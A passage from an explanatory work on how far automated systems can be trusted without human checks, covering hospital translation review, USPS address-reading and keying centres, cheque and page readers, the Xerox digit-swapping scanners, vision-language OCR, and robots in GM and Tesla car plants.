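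Today's systems would probably do better, but WMT's tests do not include discharge instructions, and a high average score on news is weak evidence about rare errors in doses. A hospital would need to know how often a system makes a dangerous mistake, and it would have to check a very large number of sentences to show that the rate was, say, one in 10,000.

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule restricting such use. It required healthcare providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when the text was critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy was essential, or when the original contained complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions will often meet at least one of these conditions.

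The rule set no error rate below which a provider could skip the review. A person still had to read such texts however good the machine became, so better translation could reduce people's share of the work only by cutting editing time. Courts have similar reasons for caution, since a mistranslated statement can affect the liberty of someone who may have no way of noticing the error.

Review also takes time. Editing 100 words at Translated's 2022 pace takes a little over three minutes, but a translator of the right language may not be available when a patient is ready to leave at three in the morning. For common languages, hospitals can share translators, much as Canada keeps one on duty for its weather alerts. If a hospital waits for a reviewer of a rare language, the patient may go home with instructions in English.

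## Reading addresses for the US Postal Service

A person can read an address that a machine could not in about four seconds, and can do so from another state, whereas reviewing a hospital's translation means reading a whole text in the patient's language. In the 1990s the US Postal Service (USPS) set up its sorting system to send such addresses to people, and expected to need this fallback for about ten years. The last of the centres where people read the addresses is still open, though it handles only a small fraction of the original work.

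### From envelope to barcode

Sorting machines have read printed addresses since the mid-1960s, but reading handwriting took another thirty years. *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, by Srihari and Setlur, dates the first handwriting system to 1996, in Tampa, Florida. Their laboratory at the University at Buffalo helped develop the technology.

The machine turns the address into a barcode and sprays it along the bottom of the envelope, so that every later machine only has to read the barcode. The barcode contains the five-digit ZIP code, four more digits for a small part of that postal area and two for the individual delivery point.

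A camera first photographs the front of the envelope. The research institute SRI describes the next steps in its own system in *Postal address recognition*. One program finds the address, and others recognise its characters and words. Finding the address can be difficult because an envelope may also carry a return address and advertising. Recognising whole words helps with joined-up writing, where it is often unclear where one letter ends and the next begins. The system then searches a directory for a valid address that fits what it has read.

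If the machine finds no match, or more than one, it sends the image to a remote encoding centre. A worker there, known as a keyer, types in the missing information, often starting from the machine's partial reading. The result goes back to the plant that holds the envelope, where a machine applies the barcode.

Sorting 1,000 letters cost more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine, according to a USPS press release from about 2001. Keyers process around 900 images an hour, so 1,000 images take one person about 67 minutes. Keying addresses for machine sorting was therefore cheaper than sorting by hand if it cost less than about $45 an hour, including equipment.

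### What the address list can detect

Very few of the addresses a person could write on an envelope exist, and the parts of a real one have to agree. If the machine misreads one digit of the ZIP code, the wrong code may belong to a different town from the one on the envelope, or to an area with no street of that name. The software can then try its next-best reading or decline the letter. The amount on a cheque can't be checked against a list of valid answers, because almost any number could be right.

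If a street had 50 valid house numbers between 1 and 999 and the machine replaced the correct number with a random one, it would hit another valid number only about 5% of the time. Checking the list would therefore catch about 95% of these mistakes. Real misreadings are less random. A 7 can look like a 1, and if both 11 and 17 exist on the street, checking the list won't catch the mistake.

The list also makes recognition easier. Once the software has the ZIP code, it only has to pick the street in that area that best matches the writing. AT&T's collect-call system had a similar advantage because its callers chose from a short menu.

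Some addresses are ambiguous even when the machine reads every character correctly. In Srihari and Setlur's example, a letter to John Doe at 123 Main St. could belong at 123 Main St. S or 123 Main St. N. The Postal Service's own list contained no names, so the agency planned to test a commercial database that could show where John Doe lived. Other failures occur when the sender leaves something out, or when a letter slips inside its envelope and the address no longer lines up with the window.

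### Thirty years of keying

The first remote encoding centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994. *The first and last of its kind* (Salt Lake Tribune, 2016) says the newspaper had earlier reported that the centre was expected to last ten years. By 1997 there were 55 centres, which processed 19 billion images that year. At one time they employed about 32,000 keyers, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union.

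The counts of centres in the table come from USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* and its annual *Postal Operations* statements for 2002, 2005 and 2006. The figures for 2024 come from USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*. The table shows annual totals as daily averages.

| Year | Centres | Images per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 52 million |
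| End of 2001 | 25 | |
| 2002 | 20 | |
| 2004 | | 16 million |
| 2005 | 15 | |
| 2006 | 12 | |
| 2015 | 1 | 5.5 million |
| 2021 | 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 million |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million |

The number of images fell about 23-fold in 27 years, a decline of 11% a year, or a halving every six years. Srihari and Setlur give a higher starting figure of 24 billion pieces for 1996, but the annual rate is almost the same.

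A more recent figure shows no further fall. The Sun quotes the centre's operations manager as telling CBS News, apparently in a July 2025 report, that the centre had processed "about one billion pieces" in the last year. That would be 2.7 million a day, but the figure is too rough to show that volume has risen since 2024.

The decline was also uneven. Volume fell by about 15% a year between 1997 and 2004, and by 9% to 10% a year over the next eleven years. It fell by only 14% in total between 2015 and 2021, then halved over the next three years.

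Part of the reason is that the Postal Service kept giving the centres new work. In 2002 it began moving the keying of flats (large envelopes, magazines and newspapers) from its plants to the centres. By 2005 the number of images of letters and flats was falling, but new machines for parcels and redirected mail were adding images. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, computers could read 99% of letters in early 2016 but only about 80% of parcels. The machines' need for help with ordinary letters therefore fell more than the total number of images suggests.

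The number of workers fell from about 32,000 to just over 730 in 2024, even faster than the number of images. If staff and volume peaked at the same time, the average number of images per worker per day roughly doubled, from about 1,600 to 3,100.

### Better reading, less handwriting and more barcodes

The Postal Service attributes the closures both to better recognition and to a big decline in handwritten letters. In a 2022 blog post, the science publisher David Crotty attributed them to better recognition alone. The early figures mostly support him. Mayer reported in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* that the machines sorted 2% of hand-addressed mail in 1997 and about 53% by July 1999. An undated Tech Monitor report gives a later figure of 86%. These are percentages of handwritten mail, so a fall in the number of handwritten letters would not by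 itself raise them.

A simple formula helps to separate the causes:

images keyed = items the machines try to read × share they fail to read.

Srihari and Setlur report that the machines successfully encoded 35% of items in 1996 and 90% in 2004. The share they failed to encode therefore fell by a factor of 6.5, from 65% to 10%, but the number of pieces that needed keying fell only fourfold, from 24 billion to 6 billion. If both sets of figures describe the same mail, the number of items the machines tried to read must have grown from about 37 billion to 60 billion. Better reading would then account for the whole decline in keying, despite the growth in volume.

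Some of the rise in the overall rate may still have come from a change in the mail. For the later period, Tech Monitor gives rates of 86% for handwritten addresses and 93% for printed ones. At these rates, a plant where half the mail is handwritten has to pass on 10.5% of its mail. If handwriting falls to a tenth of the mail, the plant passes on 7.7%, about a quarter less, without any improvement in the software.

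The causes are much harder to tell apart after 2004, because the well-known figure of 99% probably includes mail whose addresses nobody had to read. Companies that send bills or advertising in bulk can print the barcode themselves. *Procedures for Calculating Workshare Discounts for Letters* (2024), a report by the Postal Service's inspector general, found that 87% of the service's domestic market-dominant mail, which is mostly letters and advertising, earned discounts in fiscal 2022 for work the senders had done. This work includes applying barcodes, but some senders may have earned a discount for sorting or transport instead.

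If 87 of every 100 letters arrive with a barcode and the machines fail on one of the 100, they have failed on one of the 13 they had to read, or 7.7%. The 2.3 million images a day in 2024 also suggest that the 99% covers more than unbarcoded mail. They come to about 840 million a year, which is 1% of 84 billion items. So many items are unlikely to have arrived without a barcode, because the machines apparently tried to read only about 60 billion in 2004, when people wrote more letters.

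CBS News' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting* (2025) reported that about 75,000 of the 3 million letters that went through the machines at the Salt Lake City sorting plant each day were too hard to read at first. That 2.5% failure rate is two and a half times the rate implied by the national figure, though one plant may not be typical.

### Paying for fewer errors as well as more reading

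An address-reading machine can raise its read rate by accepting more doubtful matches. The Postal Service's 1999 contract with Lockheed Martin discouraged this. The contract was worth up to $153.8 million and covered upgrades to 255 machines. Mayer reports that it included incentives both for reading more than 75% of handwritten mail and for lowering the error rate, so accepting more doubtful matches might earn the contractor more from the first incentive but less from the second.

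The Postal Service expected the upgrades announced in about 2001 both to raise the read rate for letters by eight percentage points, to 93%, and to cut the error rate by up to half. It put the savings at more than $92.5 million a year once the work was complete in 2004, mainly from less keying. These were forecasts by the agency that wanted the upgrades. The 90% that Srihari and Setlur report for 2004 is below the target, but it covers only one of the two types of reader in the programme, so it does not show that the programme fell short.

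Wrongly accepted addresses are hard to count because the read rate includes them as successes. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, by Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, describes a plan to measure them with a million images of handwritten mail from at least 120 sites. For 100,000 of these images, people would work out the correct code using the postal databases. Two people could code the same image independently, and a third would settle any disagreement.

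The people and the machine in this test had to use the same version of the database, because new addresses appear and ZIP codes change, and a correct reading could otherwise count as wrong. To save time, the researchers also let people start from the machine's answer and correct it if necessary. But a person who does this may approve a plausible wrong answer that they would not have reached on their own.

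The Postal Service's public figures show changes in the error rate but not the rate itself. According to its 2005 statement, the read rate for newspapers on one machine rose by 45 percentage points while errors fell by 6%. That suggests the machine was not just accepting worse matches. But without the starting error rate, we can't calculate how many items went to the wrong place. The number could be large. If the machines had accepted 54 billion items in 2004 and got 1% of them wrong (an invented rate), they would have misdirected 540 million.

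A misdirected letter usually does less harm than a wrong dose in a translated prescription. The original address stays on the envelope, so a letter carrier can notice the mistake and send the letter on. Lawson and colleagues mention two consequences, extra handling costs and damage to the Postal Service's reputation. Because the harm is usually small, the service can let machines handle most letters without a second check.

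### The mail that machines still cannot read

Postal address reading has the clearest record of steady improvement of the histories so far. Speech recognition improved just as fast in some periods, but people continued to check many transcripts, while the Postal Service removed most of the human work. The evidence is imperfect because the number of images depends on the mix of mail as well as on recognition, and because there was little progress from 2015 to 2021.

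The ten-year forecast for the Salt Lake City centre was nevertheless wrong. In 2004, when the centre was due to close, keyers still had to deal with 6 billion pieces of mail a year. The centre was hiring in 2016 and again in 2022. John Rapp, the Postal Service's vice president for field operations support, had been more cautious. In 1999 he expected more centres to close but told Mayer that they might never become obsolete, because there could always be some mail that computers could not read.

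If the number of images keeps halving every six years, it will never reach zero. It would fall from 2.3 million a day to 100,000 by about 2051, and the Postal Service would still need someone to read those. Closing the last centre therefore depends on when it becomes cheaper to handle the remaining items another way, such as by sorting them by hand at the plants.

Some of the remaining items would be difficult even if the machine recognized every character. The Postal Record describes printed addresses that break in the middle of a word or number, and foreign senders who put the city above the street. One envelope was addressed to the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore. It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping someone there would know the house. A child's letter to "Grandma" may not contain enough information for anyone to deliver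 it.

Canada Post considered a similar centre and decided against it. Barbara Batin, who manages the Salt Lake City centre, says Canada Post chose to require customers to print their addresses instead. She doubts that the US Postal Service will do the same, because she thinks its customers value handwritten letters.

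## Reading cheques, printed pages and other documents

A machine that reads cheques has no equivalent of the Postal Service's list of valid addresses, so banks in the 1990s let machines handle only the cheques they could read with high confidence and left the rest to people.

### What the banks asked for

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) describes a cheque reader that LeCun and his colleagues built. The banks considered such a machine worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% error, which the paper writes as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong. The 1% is a share of all cheques. A machine with those figures accepts 51 of every 100 cheques and misreads one of them, so its error rate on the cheques it accepts is about 2%.

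His team tested the new system and its predecessor on the same 646 business cheques with printed amounts. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' minimum | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Earlier system | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
| New system | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

The new system left about 110 cheques to people, compared with about 200 for the old one. The share of wrong answers stayed at 1%, so nearly all of the improvement was in how many cheques the system read itself, which suits a bank with a limit on losses. However, 1% of 646 is only six or seven cheques, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.5% to about 2%. Printed cheques are also the easier kind to read. LeCun reports that the system was among the first to meet the banks' minimum on a realistic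 mixture of business and personal cheques, but he gives no detailed results for that mixture.

### How the cheque reader chose an amount

A cheque states the amount twice, in numerals and in words. To keep the system simple and fast, the researchers had it read only the numerals. On personal cheques, these are easy to find but handwritten. On business cheques, they are clearly printed but can be almost anywhere, among dates, cheque numbers and other amounts that follow phrases such as "not to exceed".

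The program picked out several areas that might contain the amount and cut each one into pieces of ink. Two touching zeros could be one piece or two, so it kept every plausible way of cutting them. A neural network then scored each piece as one of 95 characters or as rubbish. A grammar of cheque amounts ruled out any string that was not a well-formed amount and contributed to the scores of the rest. The program chose the reading with the best total score. It decided where the amount was, and where one digit ended and the next began, only after it had tried to read all the candidates.

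The total score is a poor measure of confidence, because every reading of a faint cheque scores badly. The system instead compared the chosen amount with the alternatives:

confidence = weight of all the ways to read the chosen amount / weight of all the ways to read any valid amount.

Suppose a system reading a crisp cheque gives $300.00 a weight of 60 and $800.00 a weight of 40, and on a faint cheque gives them weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Dividing each weight by the cheque's total gives $300.00 a confidence of 60% on the crisp cheque and 99% on the faint one, so the system should accept the faint cheque and send the crisp one to a clerk. The bank sets the confidence threshold for accepting a cheque. Raising it sends more cheques to clerks and lets fewer errors through.

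This measure works only if the right answer is among the alternatives. If the program misses the area that contains the amount, some other number on the cheque may receive nearly all the weight. *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR* (2018) accounts for such cases. It used a million images of printed dollar amounts from the company Orbograph, including some that a system should reject. It counts as a misread either a wrong amount with a high confidence score or any high-confidence answer to an image that the system should have rejected.

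Several American banks began using LeCun's system in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day. If 1% of its answers were wrong, as in the test, it would make 10,000 errors in every million cheques without flagging them. A machine that also read the amount in words could catch many of these errors by rejecting cheques on which the two amounts differed. But it would also reject many correct readings, because handwritten words are hard to read.

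### Testing page readers in Nevada

A page reader turns the image of a printed page into text that people can edit or search. From 1992 to 1996 the University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV) tested such products every year. The US Department of Energy funded the tests because it wanted to search a large collection of scientific and technical documents. *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy* (Rice, Jenkins and Nartker, 1995) describes the method. Four typists independently typed each text, and the researchers reconciled the four versions into a correct text. The researchers also marked the text regions on each page by hand and left out equations, advertisements and anything a person could not read.

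They counted errors the way speech researchers do for the word error rate, but by character instead of by word. Character accuracy is 100% minus the character error rate.

The 1995 energy sample contained 785 pages, averaging 1,864 characters and 272 words per page. *Quarterly Progress Report* (Nartker, 1995) gives the results for five products. The table converts its error counts into errors per page.

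| Product | Character accuracy | Character errors per page | Misread words per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExperVision | 97.81% | 41 | 11 |
| XIS | 97.63% | 44 | 12 |
| Caere | 97.44% | 48 | 12 |
| MAXSOFT-OCRON | 96.12% | 72 | 20 |
| Recognita | 96.06% | 74 | 21 |

At 97.81% accuracy, the best product gets about 41 characters wrong on a page of 1,864. To make only one error per page, it would need an accuracy of about 99.95%, which would mean halving its error rate more than five times.

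Whether 41 errors matter depends on the job. Someone who wants to publish the page has to correct them all, but someone searching for a document only needs the machine to have read the search term correctly once. Rice and colleagues consider a product that reads 90% of such terms correctly. If a term appeared three times and errors were independent, the product would miss all three occurrences only once in 1,000 cases. But a printing defect that spoils one occurrence may spoil the others too, which makes a complete miss more likely.

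### Good pages and bad pages

The researchers sorted the pages into five equal groups by the median accuracy of the products on each page. In the energy sample, the worst fifth of the pages contained roughly 75% of the errors. If that share held for ExperVision's product and the pages were of similar length, the figures would be approximately as follows:

| Pages | Character accuracy | Errors per page |
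|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | 92% | 153 |
| Other four-fifths | 99.3% | 13 |

Some of this concentration was inevitable, because the researchers defined the worst pages as those on which the products did worst. But the errors were more concentrated than in the letters, magazines and newspapers, where the worst fifth of pages had 50% to 60% of them. An owner who could identify the bad pages in advance could give them to typists and get much cleaner text from the rest. In 1995 UNLV researchers presented a method for predicting accuracy from simple features of the image.

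The bad pages had broken letters, letters that touched, difficult tables, and lines that curved because someone had photocopied a bound book. Lowering the scanning resolution from 300 to 200 dots per inch raised errors by about 50% on letters and energy documents and by 75% on magazines and English newspapers. Raising it to 400 made little difference. Garris, Janet and Klein (1997) tested three products on pages of the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal, and found character error rates from 1% to 74% as print and image quality worsened. Page quality could therefore matter far more than the choice among the leading products.

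UNLV also combined the five products by taking something close to a majority vote on each disputed character. This reduced errors to 33 per page, a fifth fewer than the best single product made. According to the UNLV Information Science Research Institute's *1994 annual report*, two such systems corrected a large share of errors but were less effective on degraded text. A likely reason is that voting cannot help when most of the products misread the same broken letter.

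The products flagged some of their own errors. They printed a special character where they could not recognise a letter, and could put a marker before a letter they had read with low confidence. An editor who checked only the most doubtful 0.5% of characters could correct 20% to 45% of the errors. Checking more flags became steadily less efficient because a growing share of them marked correct letters. Most errors remained after the 0.5% check, but a proofreader would notice many of them because they produced misspellings such as "markars".

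### How fast page readers improved

The annual tests of page readers used different pages in 1992 and 1993, so their scores do not show how the technology changed between those years. ExperVision's *Annual Test of OCR Accuracy by DOE & UNLV*, a vendor's page of extracts from the test reports, gives the best accuracy as 99.77% in 1992 and 98.14% in 1993, an eightfold difference in the error rate.

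The 1995 test allows a fairer comparison because it reused the magazine pages from 1994. Caere's and XIS's new products made 27% to 28% fewer errors than their predecessors, while Recognita's made 6% more. If errors fell 27% every year, the error rate would halve in 2.2 years, about twice as fast as speech recognition improved on Switchboard in its good periods. But one year's results for three products are not enough to show whether page reading was improving steadily.

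### The scanner that changed numbers

In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox office scanners were replacing some digits with others. On one construction plan, three rooms had areas of 14.13, 17.42 and 21.11 square metres. The scan gave all three as 14.13. The digits were sharp, and the mistake was noticeable only because rooms of different sizes were labelled with the same area.

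The scanners' software made files smaller without recognising the text. It found small patches of the image that looked alike, stored one of them and reused it in place of the others. When it matched a 6 with an 8, it could put a clean 8 where the paper had a 6. Xerox initially pointed to a warning about its lowest quality setting. Kriesel then showed that the fault also occurred at higher settings, and the company released a software fix.

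This is an unusually clear case of silent error. The wrong digit is sharp, so the reader has no reason to check the original, as they would if it were blurred. Having a clerk check the scan doesn't help if the office has thrown away the paper, because the clerk sees the same wrong number. Even a perfect page reader would copy it. The mistake can be found only by comparing the number with other information, such as the size of the room on the plan or a column of figures that no longer adds up.

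### Models that write out the page

Many newer document readers are vision-language models, neural networks that take in an image and produce text. They write out the page one piece at a time, much as Whisper transcribes speech, so each piece depends on both the image and the text already written.

Layout gave the older products a lot of trouble. People read newspaper columns one after the other, but read a table across its rows. In the Nevada tests, a page reader had to distinguish columns from tables before it could put the words in the right order. A vision-language model helps with this because it can learn layout and characters together. It can also use the rest of a sentence to identify a smudged word.

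Vision-language models use context to read unclear text, so they make different mistakes from older products. An older product might turn a damaged "payment" into "paymcnt", which a spelling checker would catch. A vision-language model is more likely to write a real word, often "payment", but it could also write "shipment" if that fits the sentence. Context helps much less with numbers, since $1,430 and $1,480 usually fit equally well.

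Old handwriting and forms offer more opportunities for such mistakes. A model may modernise an eighteenth-century spelling or replace a faded surname with a more common one, and a historian may have no reason to doubt the result. It may also fill in a box that the applicant left empty, or copy a number correctly but put it in the wrong row of a table.

A confidence score may not catch these errors. The probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to its words depend partly on how well they fit all the text so far, so a fluent guess can get a high score even when the ink gives it little support. The cheque reader's scores also combined the ink with context, but that context was only a grammar of cheque amounts.

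Researchers now test these systems on much more varied pages than UNLV used. OmniDocBench compares a system's output with annotated pages from many types of document, and scores text, tables, formulas and reading order separately. olmOCR-Bench, from the Allen Institute for AI, consists of thousands of pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a particular sentence appears in the output or whether a particular number is next to the right cell in a table.

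Neither overall score gives the rate of invented text. On a page of 1,864 characters, one wrong digit leaves a character accuracy of 99.95%, even if that digit is in the total of an invoice. A test for one sentence can pass even if the system has added another sentence elsewhere. A company that wants to rely on such a system needs to know how many accepted fields are wrong, and finding out takes a lot of checking. Even if people check 3,000 randomly chosen fields and find no errors, they can only be about 95% sure that the error rate is below one in 1,000.

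### Invoices without human touch

Companies that automate invoice processing track the share of invoices that no one has to handle, often called the touchless or straight-through rate. The commonly quoted figures appear to come from the software's vendors or from surveys they sponsor. There seems to be no independent record comparable to the Postal Service's counts of images sent to keyers.

The touchless rate would be hard to interpret even with independent figures. It can rise because suppliers send data files instead of paper, just as barcodes printed by bulk mailers can raise the share of letters that need no keying. It can also rise because a company accepts more doubtful readings, but staff then spend some of the saved time on disputes with suppliers. And a clerk may have to handle an invoice that the machine read perfectly, for example because the goods never arrived.

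Invoices do have one advantage over cheques, which is that software can check their arithmetic. Quantities multiplied by prices should give the line totals, the line totals should add up to the amount due, and the company often has its own purchase order to compare them with. These checks can catch many wrong digits, even ones that look clear. They offer little protection against errors in a supplier's new bank account number, because the company may have no earlier record to compare it with.

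## Welding, painting and assembly in car plants

A carmaker designs both the car and the factory, so it can control what reaches each machine, whereas a company that automates invoices has to accept whatever its suppliers send. The first robot on an assembly line was a Unimate, which General Motors (GM) installed in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961. It unloaded a die-casting press, which makes metal parts in a mould, according to The Henry Ford museum's record *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*. The plant produced door handles, gearshift knobs and similar hardware, and the robot followed step-by-step commands stored on a magnetic drum, as Assembly Magazine describes. The press always delivered the part in the same place, so the robot could pick it up without seeing it.

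Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year. These totals cover every industry and task, and they rise when a carmaker buys more robots to weld more cars, even if it automates no new tasks.

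### Why welding and painting came first

Spot welding joins two steel sheets by pressing them together and passing a current through them. Before the robot moves, a fixture (a rigid frame with clamps and locating pins) holds the sheets in position. The clamps can push a slightly misshapen panel into place because thin steel bends. The robot then welds the same points on every body of that model.

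Painting suits robots for a different reason: the nozzle never touches the car and covers a broad strip, so an error of a few millimetres hardly matters. Mechanix Illustrated reported that many early robots could be taught a painting or welding job once and then repeat it without tiring.

The first robots were mostly huge, and they kept moving whether or not someone was in the way, so factories fenced them off (Michigan Public, 2019). The fence protected people and kept unexpected objects out of the robot's path. Sensors in a fenced cell can check that the part is in place and the clamps have closed, and stop the line if not. The stop flags the error and interrupts production for a few minutes, but it does not damage a car.

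By the mid-1980s, robots in car plants were concentrated in welding, painting and assembly. The Association for Manufacturing Excellence describes a GM plant rebuilt around 1984, where each line had body, paint and trim departments. Automation was most evident in the body shop, where 160 robots welded, drove screws and handled parts. Robots now do almost all the spot welding and painting of mass-market cars, according to the magazine GOOD.

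### Repeatability and variation

A robot arm's data sheet usually gives its repeatability, which the international standard ISO 9283 defines. A tester sends the arm to the same point 30 times and measures where it stops. If d is the average distance of these stops from their common centre, and s is the standard deviation of those distances, then

repeatability = d + 3s.

An arm with an average distance of 0.03 mm and a standard deviation of 0.01 mm has a repeatability of 0.06 mm. Makers of large welding arms typically quote 0.05 to 0.1 mm, at most about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Small arms can achieve 0.01 to 0.03 mm.

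Repeatability differs from accuracy, which is how close the arm's average stopping position is to the programmed point. An arm can miss that point by a millimetre and still be highly repeatable. This error does little harm in welding, because a technician can correct the program once and the correction holds for every later car.

Neither measure covers variation in the parts. If a panel sits 3 mm too far left, an arm that follows a fixed path welds 3 mm from the right spot, however good its repeatability. The factory can solve this with a better fixture, which removes the variation, or with a camera and software that adjust the path. Carmakers mostly chose fixtures, which worked as long as the part was rigid.

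### Why final assembly is harder

In final assembly, workers fit wiring, seats, carpets, glass and trim into the painted body. A wiring harness, a branching bundle of cables, hangs differently each time someone picks it up, and no fixture can hold all of it still while a robot threads it through the body. A worker finds a connector by touch, pushes until it clicks and notices if it doesn't. Small deviations from stamping, welding and painting have added up by this stage, so the gap for a piece of trim varies from car to car. Cars on the same line also need different parts.

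In 1984, a speaker at a Ford robot laboratory called assembly "perhaps the big field yet untapped" (*Robots in an auto lab show off the drill that assembly lines*, The Christian Science Monitor). He said robots had lacked the precision, touch and sight for it, but thought this was beginning to change. In 2018, Max Warburton, an analyst at Sanford C. Bernstein, wrote that "automation in final assembly doesn't work" and that Volkswagen and GM were among those that had tried it and failed (quoted in Business Standard).

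Warburton's statement is too sweeping, since robots in some plants fit windscreens and wheels. But the two descriptions, 34 years apart, suggest that automation of final assembly stalled while welding and painting became almost fully automatic. Neither measures how much the share of manual work fell over that period.

### Fifty stations in a row

Even a robot that works well on its own can cause trouble on a line. Suppose a line has 50 stations, each of which runs 99% of the time, and a stoppage at one station stops them all. If stoppages are independent, the compounding rule gives

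0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%.

This calculation assumes that a station can break down while the line is already stopped. If stations break down only while they are working, each adds about 0.01 hours of stoppage per hour of production, and the line runs about 66% of the time. Either way, the line loses at least a third of its working time.

Buffers, which store part-finished cars between stations, reduce the loss. Suppose the owner divides the line into five sections of ten stations, with a buffer between each section and the next. When one section stops, the section after it can keep working on cars from the buffer between them, and the section before it can keep working until the buffer in front of the stopped section is full. Each section on its own would run 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of the time. With large enough buffers, the whole line's output approaches that level.

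Car bodies take up a lot of space, which limits the size of buffers. At 60 cars an hour, a buffer of ten bodies covers a ten-minute stop, but a three-hour stop would need 180. Buffers therefore help much more with frequent short stops than with rare long ones.

Repair crews can shorten the stops. A station that runs for an average of 495 minutes between five-minute repairs is available 99% of the time. If the crew halves the repair time, the line without buffers runs 78% of the time instead of 60.5%. But for the line to run 95% of the time, each station would have to be available about 99.9% of the time. The crew would need to fix each fault in about 30 seconds, or the stations would have to break down only a tenth as often.

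Replacing a person with a robot can make this problem worse. A worker who receives a slightly crooked part can often turn it and carry on, while a robot on a fixed path may have to stop. These stops can reduce the line's output even if the robot is faster in normal operation.

### General Motors in the 1980s

Roger Smith became GM's chairman in 1981, when Japanese carmakers were taking its customers with cheaper and more reliable cars. He hoped to catch up by replacing workers with machines. The best-known result was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985. GM planned to build 60 luxury cars an hour there with 260 robots and 4,500 workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985). The University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants* reports that the plant cost $500 million and had 50 automated guided vehicles, or driverless carts.

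IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991) summarises what the analyst Maryann Keller saw there. Robots painted each other instead of the cars. Lines stood still for hours while technicians debugged software, and computers sent instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. The University of Texas at Austin's *Results*, drawing on a 1991 magazine article, adds that robots smashed cars and that the carts often broke down. The monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, so adjustments came too late.

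Few buffers could have covered stops of several hours. The wrong body parts were a different problem, because a robot can fit the wrong part perfectly without raising an alarm. The large volume of monitoring data shows that a system can report its faults without making them easy for people to find.

In 1986, GM's two newest plants in the Detroit area employed more people and were less productive than many of its American competitors' older factories, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. GM's most productive plant in the country, with the best quality, was NUMMI in Fremont, California, a joint venture with Toyota that used relatively simple technology. Toyota's managers organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they noticed a problem, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Failure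 Reasons*.

GM also planned to build a new family of cars, the GM10s, in independent work cells, with driverless carts carrying the bodies between them. This might have reduced the stoppages, because a car with a fault could wait in its cell or go to a repair bay without holding up the others. But the carts and computers had too many faults, and Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem". With the launch in danger of running late, GM went back to the ordinary assembly line.

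It is hard to establish how much GM spent on robots alone. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts the cost of the modernisation at $40 billion to $45 billion and attributes most of it to factory automation. But the $45 billion that GM's finance chief cited in 1986 was the company's total spending on its automotive business since 1980. Assembly Magazine likewise describes a $40 billion capital programme that included new plants in several countries.

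The returns were poor. Some plants ran at 50% of capacity because of computer faults. In 1986 GM built 11.7 cars per employee, compared with 16.1 at Ford and 57.7 at Toyota. The comparison with Toyota exaggerates the gap because GM made over two-thirds of its own parts, while Toyota bought more from suppliers. But GM's internal reports showed that the Japanese cost advantage had not changed after four years of heavy spending.

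Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several American carmakers, thought GM had counted only the savings from removing production workers. An automated plant needed expensive technicians instead, and it had to run almost constantly to pay for its equipment. By this reasoning, a long stoppage cost more at Hamtramck than at a simpler plant, because GM had to pay for the machines whether or not they were working.

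### What Hamtramck kept

The plant's manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that removing unproven and misapplied technology was enough to improve production and efficiency. GM also became more cautious with Saturn, a new subsidiary meant to beat Japanese small cars on cost and quality. GM cut Saturn's planned initial output from 500,000 cars a year to 200,000. Saturn's president wanted a schedule that left time to solve each problem as it came up.

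GM cut Buick City, another of its high-technology plants, to one shift in 1987 because of poor quality and slow sales. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors* describes how the plant's production manager then visited NUMMI and brought back a six-step method for solving problems.

By 2001 Hamtramck had more than 1,100 robots, over four times as many as GM had planned for the opening, according to Automotive Design & Production. The plant built 491 cars per shift with about 3,600 staff, compared with the 4,500 GM had expected to need for a similar pace. The time needed to build a car fell from 43.1 hours in 1999 to 30.4 in 2001. Managers credited a production system that included maintenance, problem solving and more involvement by workers.

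The plant also reported that assembly errors on 133 operations fell from 382 per thousand cars to 0.024. At 982 cars a day, that would be a fall from 375 errors a day to one every 42 working days, though the company's figures may overstate the improvement. Workers still fitted the parts, but lighted buttons and light curtains (beams that detect a hand reaching through them) helped them pick the right part for each car. The devices could catch a wrong choice before it became an unnoticed error.

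### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla made a similar bet three decades later, in the same Fremont factory that had housed NUMMI. Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation* reports that the company assumed extensive automation, including robotic final assembly, would make the Model 3 cheaper to build. Tesla originally aimed to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 and later moved the target to June 2018, according to the technology site BGR. It also missed an interim target of 2,500 a week for the end of March, when output was about 2,000, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of automated systems failing.

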